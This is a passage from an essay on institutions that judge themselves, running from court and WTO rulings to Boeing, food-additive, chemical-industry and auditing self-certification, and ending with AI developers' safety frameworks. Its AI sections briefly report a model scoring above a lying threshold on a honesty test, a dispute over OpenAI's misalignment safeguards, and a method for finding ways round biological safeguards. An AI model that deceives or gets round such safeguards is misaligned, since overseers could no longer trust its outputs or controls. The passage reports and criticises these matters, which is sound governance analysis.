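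The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in 2008 in a dispute between Djibouti and France. A treaty between them let either country refuse a request for legal assistance if it considered that helping would harm its security or other essential interests. The Court accepted that this gave France wide discretion, but held that France had to use it in good faith. It also found that France had broken a separate duty to give Djibouti reasons for refusing. Lauterpacht's argument therefore holds only for promises that let the maker decide on any grounds at all. A promise that requires honest grounds is a real obligation, but other people have little reason to rely on it if nobody can examine those grounds. AI developers' voluntary commitments raise the same problem, and the developers can usually amend them too.

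France dropped its reservation in 1959, two years after losing a case to Norway because of it. The United States kept the Connally reservation until the 1980s, when it withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction after the Court decided that it could hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels there.

### The security exception in trade law

Governments have had the same argument about the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which sets the main rules for trade in goods. A country may break those rules by taking action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The exception covers actions relating to nuclear materials or military supplies, and actions taken in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that each country decides for itself whether it meets these conditions.

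In 2019 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel interpreted the exception for the first time, in Russia – Traffic in Transit. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods on their way to Central Asia. Russia replied that the restrictions concerned its security and that the panel could not examine them. The panel ruled for Russia but held that it could review the restrictions. It decided for itself whether an emergency existed, and found that the conflict between the two countries since 2014 was one. It left Russia to judge which of its interests were essential and what was necessary to protect them, provided that Russia acted in good faith and its measures had some plausible connection with those interests.

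This division answers Lauterpacht's objection, because a country can now fail the test. Saudi Arabia partly failed it in 2020. After breaking off relations with Qatar, it had stopped a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers and had not prosecuted a company that pirated the broadcaster's programmes. A panel accepted that keeping Qataris and Saudis apart might protect Saudi security, but saw no plausible connection between security and tolerating the piracy.

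The United States failed it too in December 2022, when WTO panels ruled against its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium and its requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labelled as coming from China. The panels held that neither situation was serious enough to count as an emergency in international relations. The American government rejected the rulings, said that the WTO had no authority to second-guess a country's security, and refused to remove the tariffs.

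It then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been without members since 2020 because the United States had blocked new appointments. The panel reports could not take effect while appeals were pending, and nobody could hear the appeals. The United States therefore kept the final say in practice, without persuading a panel that it had a right to it. The panels had shown that judges can review a national security claim, but their rulings still depended on the losing country's consent to the system.

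### Courts that would not treat other rulings as final

National courts can more easily resist a body that claims final authority, because other officials generally obey the courts. The leading English example began with the Suez crisis of 1956, when Egypt seized property belonging to Anisminic, a British mining company. Egypt later paid compensation to Britain, and the government assigned its distribution to the Foreign Compensation Commission, which Parliament had set up in 1950 for such payments. The commission rejected Anisminic's claim because an Egyptian organisation had since acquired the property. A statute barred courts from questioning the commission's determinations.

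In Anisminic v. Foreign Compensation Commission (decided in December 1968 but usually cited as 1969), the House of Lords ruled for the company by three votes to two. The majority held that the commission had misread its instructions and considered a question it had no right to consider. It had therefore exceeded its powers, and its decision was only a purported determination, which the statute did not protect. The argument is clever but hard to limit, because if every legal mistake takes a body beyond its powers, a statute that protects its decisions from the courts protects only the legally correct ones.

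In 1969 Parliament passed another Act, which allowed appeals to the Court of Appeal on how to interpret the commission's instructions and protected its other decisions in stronger language. This left the commission with the final say on most questions of fact, but not on questions of law.

The UK Supreme Court returned to the question in Privacy International (2019). The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about surveillance by the intelligence agencies, and Parliament had specified that no court could question the tribunal's decisions, "including decisions as to whether they have jurisdiction". The tribunal ruled that ministers could authorise computer hacking through warrants covering broad classes of property, and the campaign group Privacy International sought to challenge that ruling. By four votes to three, the Supreme Court allowed the High Court to review it for legal error.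 The court reasoned that Parliament must use still clearer words if it wants a tribunal's decisions to be final even when they are wrong in law.

Lord Sumption argued in dissent that the tribunal was already an independent judicial body and that Parliament had created it to review other people's decisions. That is a serious objection to treating it like a commission with a fund to distribute. But later events support the majority. In 2021 the High Court decided that the tribunal had misread the law and that the agencies could not rely on such general warrants. Without that review, the error would have remained the official interpretation. This is still only the High Court's opinion against the tribunal's, but the High Court was less connected to the secret system under examination.

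Judges in these cases were also ruling on their own powers. When they narrow a clause that excludes them, they enlarge their own jurisdiction, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their assurance that the rule of law requires it. In Britain, Parliament can respond with new legislation. In 2022 it barred most challenges to one type of decision by the Upper Tribunal, a senior court for disputes with government departments, and expressly included purported decisions. The High Court accepted that clause in 2023.

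Private sports organisations have used contracts to claim nearly final authority. FIFA, which governs world football, writes rules for clubs and punishes those that break them. Clubs must appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Switzerland, and can then appeal only to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which reviews awards on narrow grounds. A club can't realistically refuse these terms, because it would have no opponents to play.

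RFC Seraing, a small Belgian club, sold an investment company a share of its players' future transfer fees. FIFA, which prohibited such deals, fined the club and temporarily barred it from registering players. The arbitrators upheld most of the punishment, and the Swiss court dismissed the club's appeal. When Seraing argued in Belgium that FIFA's rule violated European Union law, the Brussels Court of Appeal treated the arbitrators' award as having settled the matter.

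In August 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that a national court could not do that unless a court in the EU had first been able to review the award effectively. Swiss courts don't qualify, because Switzerland is not an EU member and its judges cannot refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. The reviewing court must be able to examine in depth whether the award respects fundamental rules of EU law, such as those on competition and free movement, and to set aside its effects if it does not. The judges gave weight to FIFA having imposed arbitration on the club. They did not decide whether FIFA's ban on such investments was lawful, so when the case returned to Belgium, Seraing could challenge the ban in court but might still lose.

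## Self-certification in aircraft, food, chemicals and accounting

Events can disprove a manufacturer's claims about its own product more easily than they can disprove a court's reading of a statute. Investigators and economists have used evidence from such events to study companies and professions that judged themselves in four American industries.

### Aircraft

A new model of airliner needs a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets the safety rules. Each aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for both, but it delegates much of the work on Boeing's aircraft to a unit of Boeing employees, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. These employees know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays them. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every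 part of a new airliner, and Congress has repeatedly urged it to delegate more.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA allows Boeing to certify B737 MAX, B787 aircraft* (2026). On both flights a faulty sensor misreported the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had let MCAS act on a single sensor and had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds.

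Those were design failures. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that FAA guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear instructions to consider how several simultaneous alarms might affect a crew. An FAA engineer using the same guidance might also have approved the design.

Delegation made it less likely that an FAA engineer would look closely. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The transportation committee of the House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of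 this, but the committee found no evidence that anybody told the FAA. The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure and 29% feared the consequences of complaining about it.

The FAA also made two mistakes in decisions it had not delegated. One concerned how much training MAX pilots needed. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the responsible FAA group, which then left MCAS out of its training report. The other came after the first crash, when the FAA estimated that an uncorrected MAX fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash followed within months. An outside judge can therefore fail because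 the company hides something or because the judge misreads a danger it already knows about. Nobody can prove that the FAA would have caught the design flaws if it had kept all the work, but delegation removed one chance to catch them.

Congress kept delegation in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, but tightened the conditions. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it, and managers who interfere with these employees risk fines. Manufacturers must disclose details of any system that can act on critical controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings about a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond to that feature. An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against employees who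 act for the FAA, since managers could still influence their pay.

The new conditions affected the next model in the 737 MAX family, the MAX-7. When the FAA (2026) certified it in August 2026, the agency said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, crew alerts and other critical areas. It had also required changes to the flight-control software and a redesigned engine anti-ice system.

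Boeing separately lost and regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft. The FAA withdrew it for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, when production faults appeared. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported that quality findings were comparable whether Boeing or its own inspectors issued the certificates. Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has been allowed to issue all the certificates for both models. Its wider delegation runs for three years from 1 June 2025, according to the FAA (2025).

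Few regulators compare self-certification with their own decisions so directly. But the comparison shows only that two sets of inspectors found similar faults, and both may have missed others. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Four critical bolts were missing, as Walsh notes in *FAA Extends Boeing’s Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements*, and the FAA responded by capping MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. The FAA had issued every MAX certificate itself since 2019, so taking that decision away from Boeing had not prevented the fault. A final inspection would not have revealed the missing bolts, because they belonged behind a cabin wall. The FAA now argues that leaving the last step to Boeing frees its inspectors to watch earlier stages of production, when someone might have noticed that the bolts were missing.

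### Food ingredients

American food law has required approval for new additives since 1958, but it exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). The exemption covers familiar ingredients such as vinegar and salt, as well as novel ones if the scientific evidence is public and experts accept it. A company may decide for itself that an ingredient qualifies. Haynes Boone's *Your Review and Input Is Needed* (2026) explains that the company may then notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) but does not have to.

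If a company does notify the FDA, the agency may reply that it has no questions or that the evidence is insufficient. A company that expects a bad answer can ask the FDA to stop evaluating the notice. The FDA can also act later against a substance it considers unsafe by treating it as an unapproved additive. A company's decision is therefore not legally final, although in practice the FDA cannot overrule decisions it does not know about.

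*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe* (Neltner et al., 2013) examined who made the safety determinations in all 451 notices that companies voluntarily sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made the determination in 22.4% of them, and an employee of a consulting firm that the manufacturer had chosen made it in another 13.3%. In the remaining 64.3%, an expert panel made it, and the manufacturer or its consultant had selected the panel's members. One person sat on 128 of those 290 panels.

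These figures show who had a stake in the decisions, but not how many decisions were wrong. A small group of toxicologists may appear on many panels because few people have the expertise. But the sample includes only companies willing to show the FDA their reasoning, and nobody can draw a random sample of the decisions that companies did not disclose.

Even when people fall ill, the cause may remain uncertain. In 2022 nearly 400 Americans reported illness after eating a frozen lentil dish containing tara seed flour, an ingredient the FDA had not evaluated. The agency never established that the flour was responsible, but the outbreak led it to evaluate the ingredient for the first time, and in 2024 it concluded that tara flour did not qualify as "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). Slower harms, such as a small increase in heart disease, would be even harder to trace to one ingredient among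 the hundreds that people eat.

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. directed the FDA in March 2025 to explore ending the route by which companies affirm safety for themselves, according to NutraIngredients's *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026). The rule that the FDA proposed on 11 August 2026, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, would make notices compulsory, but companies would still determine safety themselves. The FDA invited comments until 9 December 2026. Under the proposal, companies could start selling a substance before they notify the FDA and continue while it considers the notice, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026).

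Any effect would be slow. Manatt calculates in *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?* (2026) that a final rule would take effect 60 days after publication and that companies would have another 18 months to comply. Companies could use a shorter procedure for ingredients already on the market, without sending the supporting safety data at first. Beveridge & Diamond note in *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026) that the FDA had long maintained that compulsory notices would demand too many resources. The agency may not have the staff to study every notice it receives. Critics also doubt that the FDA has the legal authority to require notices, so a court may have to decide.

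The proposal would still correct the most unusual feature of the present system, which is that the FDA has the power to reverse a company's decision but lacks the information it needs to use that power.

### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls found that Americans blamed the chemical industry as a whole for such events, and by 1990 only 14% viewed it favourably. Its main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Companies had to keep reducing pollution, for example, but could choose their own targets. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the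 approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Nobody from outside had to verify the reports, and the association had expelled no member for failing to comply.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions, and followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme grew from 130 member firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and these firms owned about a third of the facilities.

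Because some chemicals are much more toxic than others, King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals instead of simply adding up pounds of pollution. They gave more weight to chemicals for which companies must report even small spills in an emergency. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound reporting threshold counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and industry would normally emit in that year, and measured how far each facility was from the estimate.

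Firms were more likely to belong to the programme if they were dirtier, larger or better known than their peers. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. A stricter analysis, which compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, found no significant effect, but few firms joined or left, so it had little data to draw on. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but neither analysis found any sign that it helped.

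The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period, which a defender of Responsible Care could cite in its favour. Non-members also cut emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at roughly their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more to reduce non-members' emissions than members', perhaps by turning public attention towards companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

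The evidence for the programme is stronger on accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by about two-thirds, after allowing for differences in which firms chose to join. A companion study by the same economists found that members' plants emitted about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, whereas neighbours suffer most of the harm from routine emissions. Companies may have implemented the codes where they already had reason to prevent failures because they would have suffered much of the harm themselves.

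Firms have weaker incentives to protect the industry's reputation, because all its members share the damage. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that this tempts each firm to leave the effort to others. By 2002 the industry had added some checks, replacing the codes with a management system and introducing a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

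Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Facilities were more likely to keep this commitment when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could supplement ordinary enforcement but not replace it.

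### Accounting

For 25 years, American accounting firms reviewed each other as well as auditing other companies' books. Their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, introduced voluntary peer review in 1977 after a series of corporate frauds. Members first voted against making it compulsory, then accepted the change in January 1988. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) recounts that they did so after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had threatened to send in government inspectors.

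Every three years, a firm that audited listed companies had to let other accountants interview its staff and read a sample of its working papers. The reviewers published an opinion on the firm's quality controls. Firms could choose their reviewers, but two firms could not review each other. Critics in Congress and the press suspected that accountants would go easy on colleagues who might do the same for them.

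Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, tested this suspicion with 1,001 opinions issued between 1997 and 2003. They reasoned that clients would ignore worthless opinions. But firms with clean opinions tended to gain clients in the following year, and those with bad ones tended to lose them.

| Reviewers' opinion | Firms | Average net change in clients | Share of firms with a net loss |
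|---|---|---|---|
| No significant weakness | 453 | +3.5% | 6% |
| Significant but not serious weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 14% |
| Serious or very serious weaknesses | 41 | −6.8% | 29% |

Hilary and Lennox found no link between the opinions and changes in clients during the year before publication, which suggests that clients weren't already leaving bad firms for reasons they knew. Clients responded to weaknesses that only a reviewer could have seen, but not to those already visible from outside. Firms with clean opinions were also less likely to have clients whose accounts the SEC had found materially misleading. This is good evidence that a profession can examine itself and tell the public something true. The reviewers found at least one significant weakness in more than half the firms, so it is unlikely that they approved everyone out of courtesy.

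The choice of reviewer still mattered. Reviewers who did not compete with the firm under review gave more favourable opinions than rivals did. Hilary and Lennox read the firms' replies to their reviews and found none that disputed the findings, which suggests that rivals were not unfair. Teams chosen by the professional body were also harsher, although there were only 14 of them. The rules prevented reviewers from testing any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, which left a large gap in what they could check.

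The study excludes Arthur Andersen. Deloitte, a rival of similar size, passed Andersen in its last peer review, which ended as the collapse of Andersen's client Enron was becoming a scandal. The profession's own Public Oversight Board conceded in 2002 that people regarded peer review as clubby and not rigorous enough. The board's *Annual Report* (2002) records its decision to dissolve itself, which took effect on 1 May. That summer Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors of listed companies and can fine them or bar them from the work.

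Researchers can't test whether PCAOB inspections help by comparing inspected and uninspected auditors of listed companies within the United States, because all of them are subject to inspection. The PCAOB is also supposed to inspect the auditors of foreign companies that sell shares in the United States, but several governments refused to let it in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and reported serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed less sign of manipulating their earnings. The two groups did not observably differ before the inspections began, so a lasting difference between the countries is unlikely to explain the result. The effect appeared even where a local regulator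 already supervised auditors.

Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that the same foreign auditors' work for clients not listed in the United States also improved after a first inspection. This suggests that the auditors changed their general habits rather than preparing only the files an inspector might open.

These comparisons test public inspection against no public inspection, rather than against peer review. Peer review may have been better at informing people about audit firms. In *Auditing the auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that clients did not treat PCAOB reports as useful signals of quality, and concluded that people knew less about audit firms under PCAOB inspection. Peer reviewers had published information that PCAOB inspectors kept confidential. The PCAOB used peer review reports to find weaker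 firms to inspect first. Löhlein reviewed 47 studies and found that both systems were associated with better audits, but that the research had reached no definitive conclusions about them.

Public inspectors can come under pressure too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that there is reason to suspect the PCAOB is being pushed to overlook problems at the largest firms. This is only a suspicion, and the good results might instead mean that the firms have improved. Outsiders have little way of telling which explanation is right. Zhang and Gunny's *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* found that bad reports on smaller auditors were associated with worse audits, but its results for the largest firms were contradictory.

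### When self-certification worked

Peer review and Responsible Care were both voluntary for some firms. Accounting firms that joined peer review voluntarily received better opinions than those required to join, whereas the chemical companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than average. This is probably because peer reviewers published their findings, so a weak accounting firm risked exposure by joining. Nobody checked the claims of companies in Responsible Care, so a dirty company could benefit from the programme's reputation.

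Besides publication, the threat of action by a government regulator can make self-regulation credible. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's reactors. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, and government regulation limited the competition between them. The industry supplied the expertise for the inspections, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the power to close a plant. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

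King later drew a similar lesson from a wider range of programmes. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and on clear and impartial checks of who has complied. The Gujarat experiment, in which pollution fell once auditors no longer depended on the factories, fits this pattern. So does the finding that chemical companies prevented accidents better than pollution, if we count a company's own losses from accidents as a form of punishment. There is least reason to rely on a company's word where it would suffer little from a mistake and nobody else is checking, as with an undeclared food ingredient.

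AI developers have some of the nuclear industry's advantages. There are only a few at the frontier, they understand their systems better than most outsiders do, and a disaster at one would probably hurt the others. But they compete intensely, and they have no settled standard for judging a model, whereas accountants have one for a company's books and FAA inspectors have one for an aircraft.

Repetition also helps the older industries. Boeing builds hundreds of nearly identical aircraft a year, which is why the FAA learned something from alternating the certificates with Boeing. An AI developer releases a handful of major models, each different from the last, and may change one after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

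King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care because a law had required factories to report their emissions for years, and they note that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. Researchers can count some failures of AI systems, such as break-ins and harmful answers, but a low count may be weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Responsible Care, public inspection of auditors and the reform of aircraft certification all followed disasters. An industry that waits for a disaster to show that its judgments are unsound may suffer the harm those judgments were meant to prevent.

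## How AI developers assign themselves the decision to release

The leading AI developers wrote safety rules before any disaster forced them to. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American companies promised world leaders that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these policies and breaches of them. Each company wrote its own framework, so each also chose who would apply it.

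### From a test score to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). It aims to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as events that kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing danger much worse, for example by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a new pathogen as deadly as the worst known ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and even while it is developing a Critical one.

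Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compare the scores with levels they chose in advance. They test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, to learn what an attacker could get from it after defeating the safeguards. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, which considers all the evidence, not just the scores, and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group also assesses the safeguards, then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or protecting it better. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

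The Safety Advisory Group has little independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and can make a decision without consulting the group. The board has more power, because it can reverse the leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, belonged to that committee until September 2024. A reversal by the board would be a proper review, but the board is part of the same company.

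OpenAI also decides what the framework covers. When it is unclear whether a model falls under the rules, the Safety Advisory Group decides. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework because it thought the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

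### The same powers at five companies

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the scaling officer have the final say on release, with some involvement from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members are not supposed to have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic set up the Trust to eventually elect a majority of the board. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust has also had the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports. The polluting factories in Gujarat chose their auditors without any such approval.

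The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the executives. It also found that Meta still needed a way to audit its framework, and that xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
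| Who writes the thresholds | Staff; Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind them | Chief executive and scaling officer, with board approval | The company | The company | The company |
| Who tests | Mostly staff | Mostly staff | Mostly staff | Mostly staff | Mostly staff |
| Who declares a threshold crossed | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and scaling officer | The company | The company | The company |
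| Who decides on release | Chief executive; board can reverse | Chief executive and scaling officer; board and Trust in some cases | Executives | The company | The company, with no set link to thresholds |
| Who may amend the framework | Leadership, on the group's advice | Board, after consulting the Trust | The company | The company | The company |
| Outside check | Tests by third parties if OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible | Public comment on some risk reports; check of procedures about once a year | No independent audit of the framework | No audit of the framework | No outside approval |

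A precise threshold helps little if the company can decide which models it applies to. In its August 2025 framework, xAI set an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the rule did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when it carries out tasks by itself, as coding models often do.

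Google had promised new evaluations for any update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the newer model. Even if Google's explanation is right, it is hard to argue that the promise did not cover such a large improvement.

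### How outsiders scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria were adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

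These scores are low, but the scale is demanding because the older industries have had decades to develop their practices. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would still score only 54%. The gap between the median and the best practice was widest for governance, where the median was 20% and the best practice scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy good governance from other industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risks do not exist yet, which would make the low governance scores harder to excuse.

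Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, meaning they had not promised to have a separate team within the company check the others' work. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic, with 75%, described such a post in detail. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many also kept discretion over their most important decisions by using phrases such as "may consider", so a reader cannot tell what would count as a breach.

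The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the scoring involved subjective judgment. Some of the documents have changed since the study. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later and has amended it several times. The Future of Life Institute's index, which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, also describes updated frameworks at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. OpenAI still uses its April 2025 framework, although it published a separate document in May 2026 explaining how its practices meet new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law.

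Seven experts graded nine companies for the index, using public documents and survey answers from the five companies that responded. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. The institute is not neutral, and it selected the experts and the indicators, but Anthropic's own account of its rewrite supports the finding about pauses.

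### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain capability, the company would put certain safeguards in place or pause. The 2025 version allowed Anthropic to respond to a missing safeguard by reducing "interim risk to acceptable levels" while it finished the work. In February 2026 the company published version 3.0, which dropped the central commitment to pause.

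Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic into a very costly slowdown while its rivals kept building. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure, but the experiments on motivated bias suggest that the people making those judgments would have had trouble noticing if they had. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave the simpler reason that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

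Karnofsky's explanation points to a difficulty for any body that judges itself. The more a rule would burden the body, the stronger its motive to find that the rule does not apply. Softening the rule may therefore make the findings more honest. Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for dramatically faster AI research. This is consistent with the explanation, although a single declaration cannot show that the company would have denied meeting the threshold under the old policy. A softer rule also protects people less, because a finding that it applies obliges the company to do less.

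*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, concluded that being honest about constraints was better than retaining commitments the company would not follow. It also raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate a promise that reduced their returns. The rewrite fits their prediction and Karnofsky's explanation equally well.

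Anthropic replaced the pledge with risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals that it sets and grades itself. One goal was to build a method of finding ways round its biological and chemical safeguards that worked at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, and keeps the original wording and target date on the page. Readers can therefore check whether the company changed the goal before declaring success, but they have to trust its comparison of the method with the bounty participants.

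### The wording of OpenAI's cybersecurity rule

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project complained that the release broke OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For a model at that level, the framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this standard.

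OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model also capable of long-range autonomy, meaning that it could carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. It also said it had no robust way to test for such autonomy. Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

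The text mostly supports the critics. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" do appear beside the rule, but in the column that explains the danger rather than the one that lists what OpenAI must do. An appendix also lists several ways to meet the requirement, including showing through tests that the model cannot act autonomously. It would be strange if OpenAI could also avoid the requirement by having no such test. The best evidence for the company is another table, which lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy. This suggests that the drafters had the two in mind together, but the same entry calls for the report whenever a model is High in any category, whether or not it is autonomous.

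Readers could make this argument only because OpenAI had published a fairly definite rule. The argument had no effect on the release, since nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the dispute. Like Hart's scorer, OpenAI could be wrong about the rule and still decide the result. It could also have admitted the mistake and amended the rule, so that people would have known what to expect next time.

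### Astra reaches the Critical level

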